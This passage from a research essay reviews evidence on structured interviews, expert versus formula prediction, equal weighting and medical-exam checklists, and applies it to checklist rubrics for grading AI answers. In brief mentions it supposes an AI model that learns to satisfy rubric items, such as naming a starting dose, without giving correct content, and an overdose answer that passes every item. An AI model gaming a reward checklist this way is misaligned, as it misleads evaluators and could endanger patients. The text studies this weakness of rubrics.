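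Their calculations also make Oh and colleagues' starting point hard to accept. When an interview has a reliability of .80 and a firm hires one applicant in ten, indirect selection can reduce the spread of interview scores to 67 per cent only if the firm hires on something that correlates .90 with the interview. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about .50 between different kinds of selection method. Hiring on the interview itself would easily explain a figure of .68, but Oh and colleagues' method assumes that firms did not do this.

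Sackett and colleagues therefore left McDaniel's data and Huffcutt's studies of existing employees uncorrected for range restriction, and corrected only Huffcutt's studies of applicants. They preferred a small underestimate to a potentially large overestimate. Combining the two collections, they estimated a validity of .42 for structured interviews, the highest of any selection method they compared, and .19 for unstructured interviews. Correcting for the most severe indirect restriction they considered plausible would raise these figures only to .45 and .21.

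Validity still varies a good deal around these averages, with standard deviations of .19 for structured and .16 for unstructured interviews. About one in ten structured interviews would have a validity below .18, and about one in ten unstructured interviews would have a validity below −.01. This reverses McDaniel's finding that validity at the low end was worse for structured interviews.

If Sackett and colleagues are right, reliability explains only part of the advantage of structured interviews. Multiplying the .19 for unstructured interviews by 1.325 to adjust for reliability gives .25, so about three-quarters of the gap between .19 and the .42 for structured interviews would have another cause. However, the unstructured estimate is based on 3,125 people, of whom 2,594 come from Huffcutt's collection. For McDaniel's data alone, they give .37 for structured and .27 for unstructured interviews,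 and reliability could account for nearly all of that difference. Their case against the large corrections is convincing, but the size of the gap that remains after adjusting for reliability is much less certain.

Missing studies could change the comparison too. In an unbiased collection, the results of small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Oh and colleagues found that McDaniel's collection seemed to lack structured-interview studies with weak results. To restore the balance, they used the trim-and-fill method, which added 19 hypothetical results to the 106 real ones and lowered the estimate for structured interviews from .562 to .450. The method added nothing to the 39 unstructured results, so that estimate stayed at .556. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at .35 to .54 for structured interviews and .45 to .64 for unstructured ones.

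This adjustment matters even if one rejects every correction for range restriction. In Oh and colleagues' analysis, it reduces the observed validity of structured interviews from .27 to .20, close to the .19 for unstructured interviews. But nobody can check whether the missing studies exist, and Oh and colleagues treat the adjustment as a sensitivity test. The scatter could also be uneven because the researchers who ran small studies designed better interviews.

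Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), in *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, studied validity separately for the different qualities that interviews measure. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), interviews explained 9 per cent of the variance in job performance in a sample of over 30,000 people, and both structured and unstructured interviews predicted weakly. This corresponds to a correlation of .30, which lies between Sackett and colleagues' two estimates, although the article presents it as a failure of interviewing.

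### Better questions or a better format

To write a structured interview, someone usually has to work out what the job requires. The advantage of structured interviews may come from that work, and an interviewer who had done it might ask equally good questions without a script. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* argues that structured interviews do well partly because they measure the same knowledge, skills and abilities that employers later assess on the job. This match is more likely when the employer has analysed the job first.

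McDaniel and colleagues' data support the idea that an interview's content affects how well it predicts job performance. Situational interviews, which ask what a candidate would do in a particular situation, had a validity of .50, compared with .39 for other interviews about the job and .29 for interviews in which psychologists assessed personal traits. These differences may partly reflect structure, because all the situational interviews were structured and most of the psychological ones were not. Among interviews about the job, structured ones still averaged .44 and unstructured ones .33. But "about the job" is broad enough to include both a careful set of questions and a chat about someone's last employer.

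Structure could also exclude useful information. Oh and colleagues suggest that interviewers learn more about a candidate's general mental ability and personality from free conversation, and both help predict performance. In one meta-analysis they cite, by Salgado and Moscoso, ability correlated .41 with ratings from unstructured interviews and .28 with those from structured ones. The correlations for emotional stability were .38 and .08. This might explain why structured interviews had no advantage in predicting success in training, which probably depends heavily on the ability to learn. But the evidence on ability is inconsistent. Another meta-analysis found correlations of .29 for interviews with low structure, .48 for medium and .22 for high.

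A good interviewer may also know when to leave a topic and when to press further. Oh and colleagues describe a study by Dipboye and colleagues of five interviewers who assessed 446 people. The interviewers' combined scores had a validity of only .07 to .12, but two of them individually had validities of .29 and .44. A script might have helped the weaker interviewers but made these two less accurate.

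The meta-analyses mostly compare interviews that differ in both content and format, so they cannot show how much a scoring guide adds to good questions. An employer could separate the two by giving two groups of interviewers the same job analysis, but only one group fixed questions and a scoring guide.

### What supervisors and candidates know

Criterion contamination is a risk in these studies because some supervisors may have interviewed and chosen the candidate themselves, which would give them a reason to see the new employee as a success.

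None of the meta-analyses compares supervisors who knew the interview result with those who did not. The nearest evidence comes from McDaniel and colleagues, who separated performance ratings that supervisors gave only for research from those that employers collected for administrative purposes, as part of normal staff appraisals. Earlier studies had found administrative ratings more lenient and more affected by halo. For interviews about the job, the validities after correction for range restriction were:

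| Performance ratings | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| For research only | .51 | .38 |
| Administrative | .37 | .41 |

Structured interviews had an advantage only when the criterion was a research rating. McDaniel and colleagues regard research ratings as more accurate, because company policy and other irrelevant influences distort staff appraisals. If they are right, the flaws in staff appraisals hid the benefit of structure. A shared bias could produce a similar pattern. If interviewers and managers both reward charm, an unstructured interview may predict a manager's general impression well without predicting good work. Neither explanation has much support yet, because the figure for unstructured interviews and research ratings comes from only nine correlations and 531 people. The comparison also can't rule out the original concern, since a supervisor who gives a research rating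 may still remember the interview.

Candidates can also affect what an interview measures. Some are better at guessing which qualities the interviewer is scoring, and they tend to get higher scores. Melchers, Klehe and colleagues (2009), in *I know what you want to know*, studied how this ability affects interview performance and whether the interview measures the intended qualities. For example, a candidate who realises that a question about a difficult customer is meant to test patience can describe responding patiently, even if they are usually impatient.

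The usual reply is that guessing what other people want may itself be useful at work. Someone who can tell what an interview question is testing may also recognise what a manager expects or what a customer is worried about. If so, this ability makes interviews a worse measure of patience but may help them predict overall job performance. An employer could remove much of the advantage by telling every candidate what the interview will score, but the interview might then predict performance less well.

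This defence depends on the candidate using the same skill after getting the job. It would be weak for an AI model that had learned to mention a starting dose because a checklist rewarded doing so, unless the model had also learned to give the correct dose.

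## Combining judgements by formula or in the head

Conway and colleagues found that having several interview ratings helped only when a formula combined them. Psychologists have studied how best to combine information, as a separate step from collecting it, since the 1950s. They use the same information about a person to make two predictions of, for example, a diagnosis or a student's grades, one by expert judgement and one by formula, and check both against what happened. The formula's predictions are usually at least as accurate as the expert's. This is a good reason to add up checklist items by a fixed rule, but many of these formulas took their weights from known outcomes, which people who write AI checklists seldom have.

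### Experts and formulas with the same information

The American psychologist Paul Meehl opened the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, with statistical or actuarial prediction, in which a rule derived from past cases turns the facts into a score. Meehl found only about twenty studies that compared the two, and in almost all of them the rule was at least as accurate as the clinicians.

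Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, counted nearly a hundred comparisons and reported the same pattern in virtually all of them. They also explained that a fair comparison gives the expert and the formula the same data and tests the formula on new cases, because it will look good on the cases used to build it.

The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. In around half, neither was clearly ahead. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. Meehl's own summary was a little more favourable to formulas. In a 1996 preface,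 quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies favoured clinicians. A later review of 67 mental-health studies, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

For hiring and university admissions, the gap is often wider. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, collected 25 samples in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcome. They did not allow any formula to use information the experts lacked. Because a formula partly fits chance patterns in the group it was built on, they also lowered the formulas' correlations, first with a mild correction and then with an estimate of how well the same weights would predict outcomes in a new group.

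| Outcome | Expert | Formula | Formula, new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Promotion | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Job training | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grades | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic success | .46 | .47 | .46 |

Under the stricter correction, experts and formulas predict two of the five outcomes equally well. The training figures come from only two samples, with 188 people in total. Still, before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, and the exception was a sample of 38 students. Range restriction matters less here than it did for interviews, because the two correlations usually come from the same people and should shrink together. Contamination would probably favour the experts. If a company promotes people partly on its assessors' verdicts, those verdicts will seem to predict promotion, which may be one reason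 the gap between experts and formulas is small for that outcome.

People supplied much of the information that these formulas added up, including ratings of interviews and simulated office exercises. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts are good at collecting information but poor at combining it. A checklist divides the work in a similar way, with a nurse judging each item and a formula adding up the results.

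### Why equal weights do so well

The weights don't even have to be good. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that a formula can beat experts even when all its weights are equal. In one of Dawes's examples, two people apply for a graduate course. The first has an entrance test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the second has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant, so each number first has to be converted to its distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of .2.

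| Applicant | Test | Grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (750 − 650) / 50 = 2.0 | (3.3 − 3.5) / .2 = −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | (680 − 650) / 50 = 0.6 | (3.7 − 3.5) / .2 = 1.0 | 1.6 |

With equal weights, the second applicant comes out ahead. If the test counted double, the first would win by 3.0 to 2.2, so weights can decide a close case. Over a whole group they matter much less. Suppose three cues, as psychologists call the pieces of information behind a prediction, correlate .40, .30 and .20 with later success and not at all with one another. The best and the equal weights then give:

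best weights: √(.40² + .30² + .20²) = .54

equal weights: (.40 + .30 + .20) / √3 = .52

An expert given the same cues might weigh them equally on average but not in every case, counting good grades for more with one applicant and less with the next. If the expert's verdicts correlate .75 with the expert's average policy, and the departures from it are random, validity falls to .52 × .75, or .39. Irrelevant cues lower it further. If the expert also gives a confident manner the same weight as the other cues, and it has nothing to do with later success, validity would be .90 / √4, or .45, with perfectly consistent verdicts and about .34 with the same inconsistency as before.

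The departures may not be random, since an expert may have a good reason to treat one applicant differently. In this example, they would have to correlate about .23 with whatever the three cues fail to explain just to make up for the lost consistency. Kuncel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that such correlations are typically zero or very small.

Researchers can also remove the inconsistency directly through what psychologists call bootstrapping. They work out the weights that best reproduce an expert's past verdicts, then use that formula in place of the expert. In one study that Dawes describes, 26 of 29 such formulas diagnosed psychiatric patients better than the psychologists they imitated. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found that the advantage of bootstrapping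 increased after correction for measurement error and similar faults. A study of bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies seemed to be an exception, because 77 per cent of the officers beat their own models. After a second researcher rescaled some very lopsided financial ratios, 72 per cent of the models beat the officers they imitated.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan compared these imitations with formulas using equal or random weights, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

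| Prediction | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by professors | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values given to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

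Equal weights beat the judges in every row. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights on new cases. The evidence is limited, though, because both rows on grades concern the same 90 students, and the .19 for the admissions committee comes from only 23.

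### Conditions on the cues

Equal weights work only if the cues are relevant and scored in the right direction. In the three-cue example, scoring the weakest cue backwards lowers validity from .52 to (.40 + .30 − .20) / √3, or .29, which is worse than using the best cue alone. A higher value on a cue must also go with a better outcome, whatever the values of the other cues. If it does, equal weights can work even when the true relation is fairly complicated. The experimenters who assigned values to ellipses multiplied pairs of features together, and simple addition still reached .97.

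AI answers can easily break this last condition. Plain language usually makes medical advice better, but when the advice is to take a hundred times the correct dose, plain language makes it more dangerous because it is easier for the patient to follow.

Equal weights also do badly when one item matters far more than the others. In a hypothetical checklist of ten uncorrelated items, the one on the correct dose might correlate .60 with the safety of an answer and each of the other nine .05. The equally weighted total would then correlate (.60 + 9 × .05) / √10, or .33, with safety, compared with .60 for the dose item alone.

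Dawes recommends equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, if people know which cues matter and in which direction. The Denver police once had to choose a new bullet amid a public row over injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those qualities, and weighted the qualities equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. Checklists for AI answers usually have to rely on agreed qualities too, because there is no measured outcome. But all except eight of the bullets in Denver were plainly inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. The result depended mostly on the choice of qualities and the experts' ratings.

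### Separate and overall ratings compared directly

Many of these formulas combined human ratings with test scores and grades, whereas with a checklist the same person supplies all the numbers. The closest study to this with an objective outcome is Einhorn's from 1972, which Dawes summarises. Doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, coded a list of features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors had evidently noticed relevant information that their overall ratings failed to reflect. However, Einhorn took the weights from the survival data, so the study doesn't show how well a list with weights fixed in advance would have done.

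Other comparisons have no outcome against which to check the judgements. In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) report that the US National Institutes of Health had refused to score research proposals on separate qualities because nobody had tested the method on scientific material. They therefore asked people at conferences to give talks either one overall rating or five separate ones. Raters who gave separate ratings agreed with each other more in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those four and across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, with posters, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

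Nobody knew which talks were best, so the gain in agreement could have come from less random error or from more shared error. The separate ratings also varied less in 35 of 43 sessions, but this is weak evidence because an average of five ratings usually varies less than a single rating.

*Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions* (1992), an experiment in decision analysis, reports significantly less random error when people judged an option's attributes separately and a formula added up the judgements than when they judged the option as a whole. The number of attributes made no significant difference. If the same is true of checklists, a developer who wants steadier ratings would gain little by lengthening a checklist from ten items to thirty, though the longer list may still cover more of what can go wrong.

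Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, tried to test validity more directly. In two experiments, participants evaluated colleges described by four cues. They gave each college an overall rating, rated each cue separately, and compared colleges in pairs. The combined separate ratings followed the cues more closely than the overall ratings did. This is to be expected, because a sum of ratings of four cues is bound to follow those cues. Following them more closely would be better judgement only if the four cues were all that mattered and adding them was the right way to combine them.

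The paired comparisons are a somewhat better test, because they show which college a participant preferred. Separate ratings matched the comparisons better than overall ratings did with 10 colleges, but not with 60. Even the result for 10 colleges shows only that participants' judgements were consistent with each other, because someone with mistaken ideas about colleges could be perfectly consistent in all three tasks.

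Participants preferred giving overall ratings in every experiment. The third experiment, on job applicants, tested whether people prefer overall ratings because these make it easier to include considerations that appeal to them but shouldn't count. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant cues, which fits that explanation. In AI feedback, a confident tone or tidy formatting could influence an overall rating in this way, as could a justified worry that no checklist item covers.

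### The Israeli army interview

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found a way to keep both kinds of rating. In 1955, as a 21-year-old lieutenant, he had to design a new interview for recruits to the Israeli army. RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011) describes the old system, in which interviewers chatted with a recruit for fifteen minutes and then decided where to send him. Their decisions had little to do with how recruits performed a few months later.

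Kahneman had just read Meehl's book. In *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, a podcast interview from the Alliance for Decision Education, Kahneman recalls choosing six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and writing a set of questions for each. Interviewers had to finish and score one trait before starting the next. They hated it, and one complained, "You are turning us into robots." Kahneman told them that the questions would take care of validity and that their job was to be reliable. As a compromise, he let them add a rating of their own after the six scores, by closing their eyes and judging how good a soldier the recruit would be.

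The new interview predicted performance much better than the old one. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes rating was as accurate as the average of the six scores, and it added information the scores lacked. The army combined the two in its final score.

The average of two equally valid ratings can be more valid than either one if they are not too closely correlated. For example, if each rating had a validity of .30 and the two correlated at .60 (invented figures), their average would have a validity of .30 × √2 / √1.60, or about .34. The extra rating can help in this way without adding any special insight, since it may just cancel some of the random error in the six scores.

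Kahneman's account is a recollection from nearly seventy years later and gives no correlations. It is still useful because it partly separates the effect of what interviewers attend to from the effect of how their scores are combined. Both the old and the new interviewers ended with an overall impression, but only the new ones had first gone through six traits. If their impressions were then as accurate as the formula, much of the improvement came from what they asked and noticed, and less from the arithmetic. Kahneman thinks the order is essential because interviewers who start with an overall impression tend to spend the rest of the interview justifying it, while delaying it keeps the separate scores more independent.

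Raters of AI answers could easily do the same. The two nurses would work through their ten items and then rate how safe they thought the answer was overall. The overall rating would let them record a worry about the dose that no item covered, although marking ten items "yes" might make them less inclined to look for other problems.

### When to overrule the formula

In Meehl's best-known exception, a professor goes to the cinema every week, so a formula based on past behaviour predicts another visit tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare to appear in the past data, easy to verify, and almost certain to keep the professor at home.

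Few reasons for overruling a formula are that good. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and reverse more of the formula's correct conclusions than its incorrect ones. In one study they describe, by Leli and Filskov, a formula for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction classified 83 per cent of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians with the same test results classified 58 per cent correctly, or 75 per cent when they also saw the formula's answer. Inexperienced clinicians improved from 63 to 68 per cent. Even with the formula's answer, both groups were less accurate than the formula alone.

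If a formula is right in 83 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a clinician who overrules it at random will be wrong in 83 per cent of the overruled cases. The clinician breaks even only if the formula was wrong in half of those cases, about three times the share expected by chance. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts start from the formula's score, make only limited changes and write down their reasons, so that someone can later check whether the changes helped.

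This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. Dawes's critics Remus and Jenicke objected that the mistakes in such studies have different consequences. Dawes replied that they had not named any consequences that would favour the experts. For medical advice, these are easy to name. If a nurse flags a safe answer, a pharmacist loses a few minutes, but a missed hundredfold dose could kill someone. Nurses' flags could be worth checking even if nine out of ten were wrong, as long as a flag only sends the answer to the pharmacist. There is a much weaker case for letting nurses raise a failing score because they like the answer.

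### Where the weights of an AI checklist come from

An actuarial formula uses weights that were fitted to outcomes or at least tested against them. A checklist reward also uses a fixed formula, but its weights are usually ones that whoever wrote the list thought reasonable. In HealthBench, for example, the physicians who wrote the items also set their point values. The evidence for mechanical combination therefore only partly applies to checklists. The formula applies the same rule to every answer, and Dawes's results suggest that moderately wrong weights do little harm. Neither fact helps if the list lacks an important item, or if one item should outweigh all the others.

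Fitting the weights is difficult when every question has its own checklist, as in HealthBench, because no item recurs often enough. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by asking the same nine questions about every text, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality. A language model gave a probability for each possible answer to each question. A small neural network then learned to predict each human judge's overall satisfaction from these probabilities, using some parameters specific to each judge to account for personal standards. On conversations where people asked an AI model for information, the network's typical error was less than half a point on a scale from 1 to 4, about half that of the language model used without the network.

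*AutoMetrics* (Ryan and colleagues, 2025) uses human feedback to shape the questions as well as their weights. A language model proposes questions after seeing some of the feedback, and a regression combines them with existing automatic measures to match people's ratings. The method needs fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback, so it is practical for a small project. With so little data, though, equal weights are an obvious alternative to test it against, given Dawes's results.

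Both methods closely resemble bootstrapping. They fit a formula to people's verdicts, so they can remove the inconsistency in those verdicts but not the errors that people share. Suppose half of a set of otherwise similar medical answers contain the wrong dose, and raters do not notice and are equally satisfied with both halves. The fitted weight for "the dose is correct" will be zero. Giving that item the same weight as the others would produce more accurate scores.

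A developer could instead fit the weights to a pharmacist's verdicts. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a ten-item list would need 150 to 200 answers, which a pharmacist could check in a few days. But if only one answer in a hundred contains a dangerous dose, 200 answers will include about two, far too few to estimate the dose item's weight. The developer would have to collect dangerous answers on purpose or plant errors, as Farrow and colleagues did.

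## Examinations scored by checklist and by overall rating

Medical examiners often score the same performance with a checklist and with an overall rating. Comparing the two scores can show what a checklist misses, without the differences in questions and candidates that complicate the interview studies. Few examination studies check the scores against an outcome as good as later job performance, and most compare them with the candidates' experience or with another test.

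### Timed stations and two kinds of score

In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a series of timed stations. They might question an actor playing a patient with headaches at one station and stitch a wound on a model at the next. An examiner at each station watches and scores them. Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced the format in the 1970s.

An OSCE checklist names specific actions, such as asking when the pain started, and the examiner usually marks each one as done or not done. Medical educators call an overall rating a "global rating scale", which can mean either a single verdict or a few graded judgements about general qualities that apply to any task. Some studies therefore compare yes-or-no items with graded ones as much as they compare many judgements with one.

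### Why experienced doctors can score badly

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) tested three groups of 14 people: clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), residents training in family medicine, and practising family physicians. Each participant interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients, for 15 minutes each. An examiner scored every interview with a yes-or-no checklist and an overall rating. The family physicians received the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores. If experience is a fair sign of skill, the checklist scores ranked the groups in the wrong order.

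Chumley writes in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* that experts generally score low on these checklists because they reach a diagnosis and a treatment in fewer steps, which is the usual explanation. On a list of twenty questions, a doctor who needs only eight gets 40 per cent, while a student who asks all twenty gets full marks even without understanding the answers.

A checklist can also give two people the same mark for very different thinking. In Chumley's example, two students ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggests migraine. The other asks every patient these questions. Both students get the marks, although an experienced doctor watching them would see the difference.

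Chumley traces part of the problem to how people write the checklists. Experts vary so much in what they ask a patient that a panel keeps only the items everyone accepts. Many of these are general questions, such as when the symptoms started, which a student can ask without knowing any medicine. Checklists for practical skills may have a similar problem. *Comparison of Two Simulated Procedural Assessment Formats in Attending Emergency Physicians* suggests that doctors with years of independent practice may leave out steps with no known effect on safety, such as filling a central line's tubing with fluid before placing the line.

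The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, classified every utterance in videotaped interviews by 14 clerks, 14 residents and 14 family physicians. Questions made up 76 per cent of what the clerks said and 67 per cent of what the physicians said. The physicians spent more of their time on summaries, empathy and information, but the differences were subtle, and only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups. In the 1999 study, participants also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference, but neither study showed that the physicians' shorter route led to better diagnoses.

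### What comparing novices with experts can prove

Hodges and colleagues used a known-groups comparison, which checks whether a test gives higher scores to people who ought to be better. Cook (2015), in *Much ado about differences*, argues that passing this check proves little, because senior doctors differ from students in many ways. Scores that rise with seniority might reflect skill in cardiology, skill in lung medicine or even, in Cook's example, grey hair. Failing the check is more informative, because a test of clinical skill that cannot separate students from practising doctors is probably flawed.

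The 1999 result is therefore stronger evidence against those two checklists than for overall ratings. An examiner may give a calm fifty-year-old a high rating partly for looking like a doctor, which would be criterion contamination.

Cook also objects that an examination normally has to rank people with similar training, and a difference between the average scores of novices and experts doesn't show that it can do this. Cook adds that putting novices and experts in one sample inflates reliability, because the large gap between the groups increases the variance in true scores.

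Later evidence suggests that the reversal is uncommon. Wood and Pugh point out that the case against checklists rests mainly on those two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Only one station had overall ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations. However, even fourth-year residents have had much less time to learn shortcuts than established family physicians, so these examinations may not have tested anyone experienced enough to show the problem.

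### Surgeons' ratings and finished operations

The result of the candidate's work is a better criterion. In 1998, Regehr and colleagues reported on 53 surgical residents who performed simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, one qualified surgeon completed a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating.

Reliability across stations was .79 for checklist scores, .89 for overall ratings given after the checklist and .85 for overall ratings given without one. Checklist scores explained 58 per cent of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71 per cent. Surgeons who had no checklist gave overall ratings about as reliable and valid as those of surgeons who had just filled one in, so going through the items first apparently did not help these raters notice more.

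Greater consistency accounts for a good part of the advantage of overall ratings. Under the attenuation formula, the share of variance explained rises in proportion to reliability. If the checklist's reliability were .89 instead of .79, it would explain .584 × .89/.79, or 66 per cent, of the variance, which is more than half of the way from 58 to 71 per cent. The rest of the gap suggests that the surgeons saw something relevant that the checklist left out, although the sample is too small to separate the two effects precisely.

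The examiners might have given senior residents higher overall ratings because they recognised them. But Regehr and colleagues also had independent evaluations of the results of the operations, which showed a very similar pattern. A resident's confident manner does not make the finished surgery look better to someone judging it separately, so this is the best evidence in the clinical studies that overall ratings can be more accurate than checklists.

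Another examination, of 96 preclinical students at eight stations, showed no such advantage. Examiners used detailed checklists for 39 students and gave the other 57 only a single overall rating at each station, so the checklist could not influence the overall ratings. The two formats were equally reliable, both between raters and across stations, and correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test. With groups this small, though, the correlations would have had to differ by roughly .4 for the difference to be statistically significant. Preclinical students also have little of the expertise that a checklist is supposed to miss.

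### Pooled results and a new comparison from Rwanda

Sherbino's *A Checklist Manifesto* summarises a 2015 review in which Ilgen and colleagues pooled results from 45 studies of simulated medical tasks, with 1,819 learners in total. All the studies used both checklists and overall ratings, but some did not report every figure.

| Reliability | Overall ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | .78 (23 studies) | .81 (21 studies) |
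| Across stations | .80 (10 studies) | .69 (10 studies) |
| Between items on the same form | .92 (6 studies) | .66 (4 studies) |

Checklists did little to improve agreement between examiners in these examinations. Overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next, perhaps because they capture general skill and because examiners can use the same rating form at every station, while each task needs its own checklist. Ilgen and colleagues concluded that checklists had performed better than earlier work suggested, both in agreement between examiners and in distinguishing between trainees.

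The review is a limited guide to judging AI answers. It excluded examinations with actors as patients, and nearly all the studies assessed technical skills such as surgery. The median study had 27 learners, and hardly any studies reported whether the raters were trained.

Scores in the two formats correlated .76 on average. When one examiner gives both scores, a mistake in one can carry over to the other, so a high correlation is not strong evidence that the formats are interchangeable. Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, found a higher correlation, .92, in a final examination of 36 students at 15 stations in Rwanda. Each examiner there chose fail, borderline or pass just after going through every checklist item, although the software hid the checklist total.

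Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the overall rating was better than the checklist at finding weak students. Examiners failed six performances on the overall rating, whereas no student scored below the pass mark of 64.4 per cent on any checklist. The paper's other figures make the checklist result hard to believe. At one station the average checklist score was 73.3 with a standard deviation of 10.7, so about seven of the 36 students would have failed if the scores followed a bell curve. The paper is an unedited early version and may contain a mistake.

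The ten-point higher average for overall ratings also means little, because the conversion to percentages turned every pass into 100. At two stations, all 36 students passed on the overall rating, so it could not distinguish between them.

### Better items and serious errors

If checklists penalise experts for skipping unnecessary questions, one remedy is to remove those questions. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) started with lists of about 20 items for six patient cases. Four clinicians picked out the items that help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses. The researchers then compared 155 fourth-year students' scores on the full lists with their scores on the selected items.

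Internal consistency rose from .80 to .92 with the short lists, although shorter tests are usually less reliable. The actors playing the patients also marked the short lists more accurately, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of .84, compared with .75 for the long ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform many of the items left off the short lists without thinking, so those items add irrelevant variance. Reliability across cases barely changed, from .504 to .533, and the study did not compare scores with any outcome outside the examination. It shows that the short lists measured something more consistently, but only suggests that this was clinical reasoning.

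*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found that a checklist and an overall rating both distinguished between levels of expertise among 45 physicians performing ultrasound scans of the heart, but the checklist was more reliable. Its items used a five-point scale, which may explain why it did better than the usual yes-or-no checklist. Chumley considers checklists ideal when there is one best way to do something, such as starting an intravenous line or preparing an aircraft for take-off.

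A candidate can make serious errors and still get a high total on a checklist. In a study of 34 candidates performing a medical procedure, examiners' overall ratings identified 11 as incompetent, although each had scored above 80 per cent on two different checklists. All 11 had made serious errors. A score below 80 per cent was a strong sign of incompetence, but a higher score did not show that a candidate was safe.

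Overall ratings can fail in the same way. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, describes an assessment in which examiners saw surgical residents damage nerves or veins 11 times. Neither the checklist nor the overall rating scale adequately reflected this damage. A pass-or-fail verdict came closest to doing so, because cutting a nerve or major blood vessel meant failing.

The literature review *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies* found that many checklists had no item for important safety steps such as handwashing. Adding an item for such a step may barely change the total score, so some examiners give zero for the whole performance if a candidate misses a mandatory step.

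A checklist can also list errors instead of correct actions. *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture* cites such a list by Ma and colleagues for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. The list's internal consistency was only .35, yet Ma and colleagues still recommended it for identifying incompetence. This is reasonable because serious errors need not occur together. A candidate who contaminates the needle may well insert it in the right place, but the contamination alone can harm the patient.

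### Can any list capture the quality of an essay?

Essays present a harder problem because they can be good in many ways. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no list written in advance can cover them all. Published lists for essays usually have 6 to 12 items, but Sadler once compiled more than 50 from such lists and could have added more. Any usable list is therefore a sample, and some essays will succeed or fail because of something not on it. A marker who notices something unlisted cannot count it without breaking the promise to students that only the listed items matter.

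Sadler proposes a two-part test of whether a list is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding piece of work that is less than excellent on any item, or a piece that is strong on every item but not good. The thyroid checklist fails the second part because an answer with a hundredfold overdose can satisfy all ten items.

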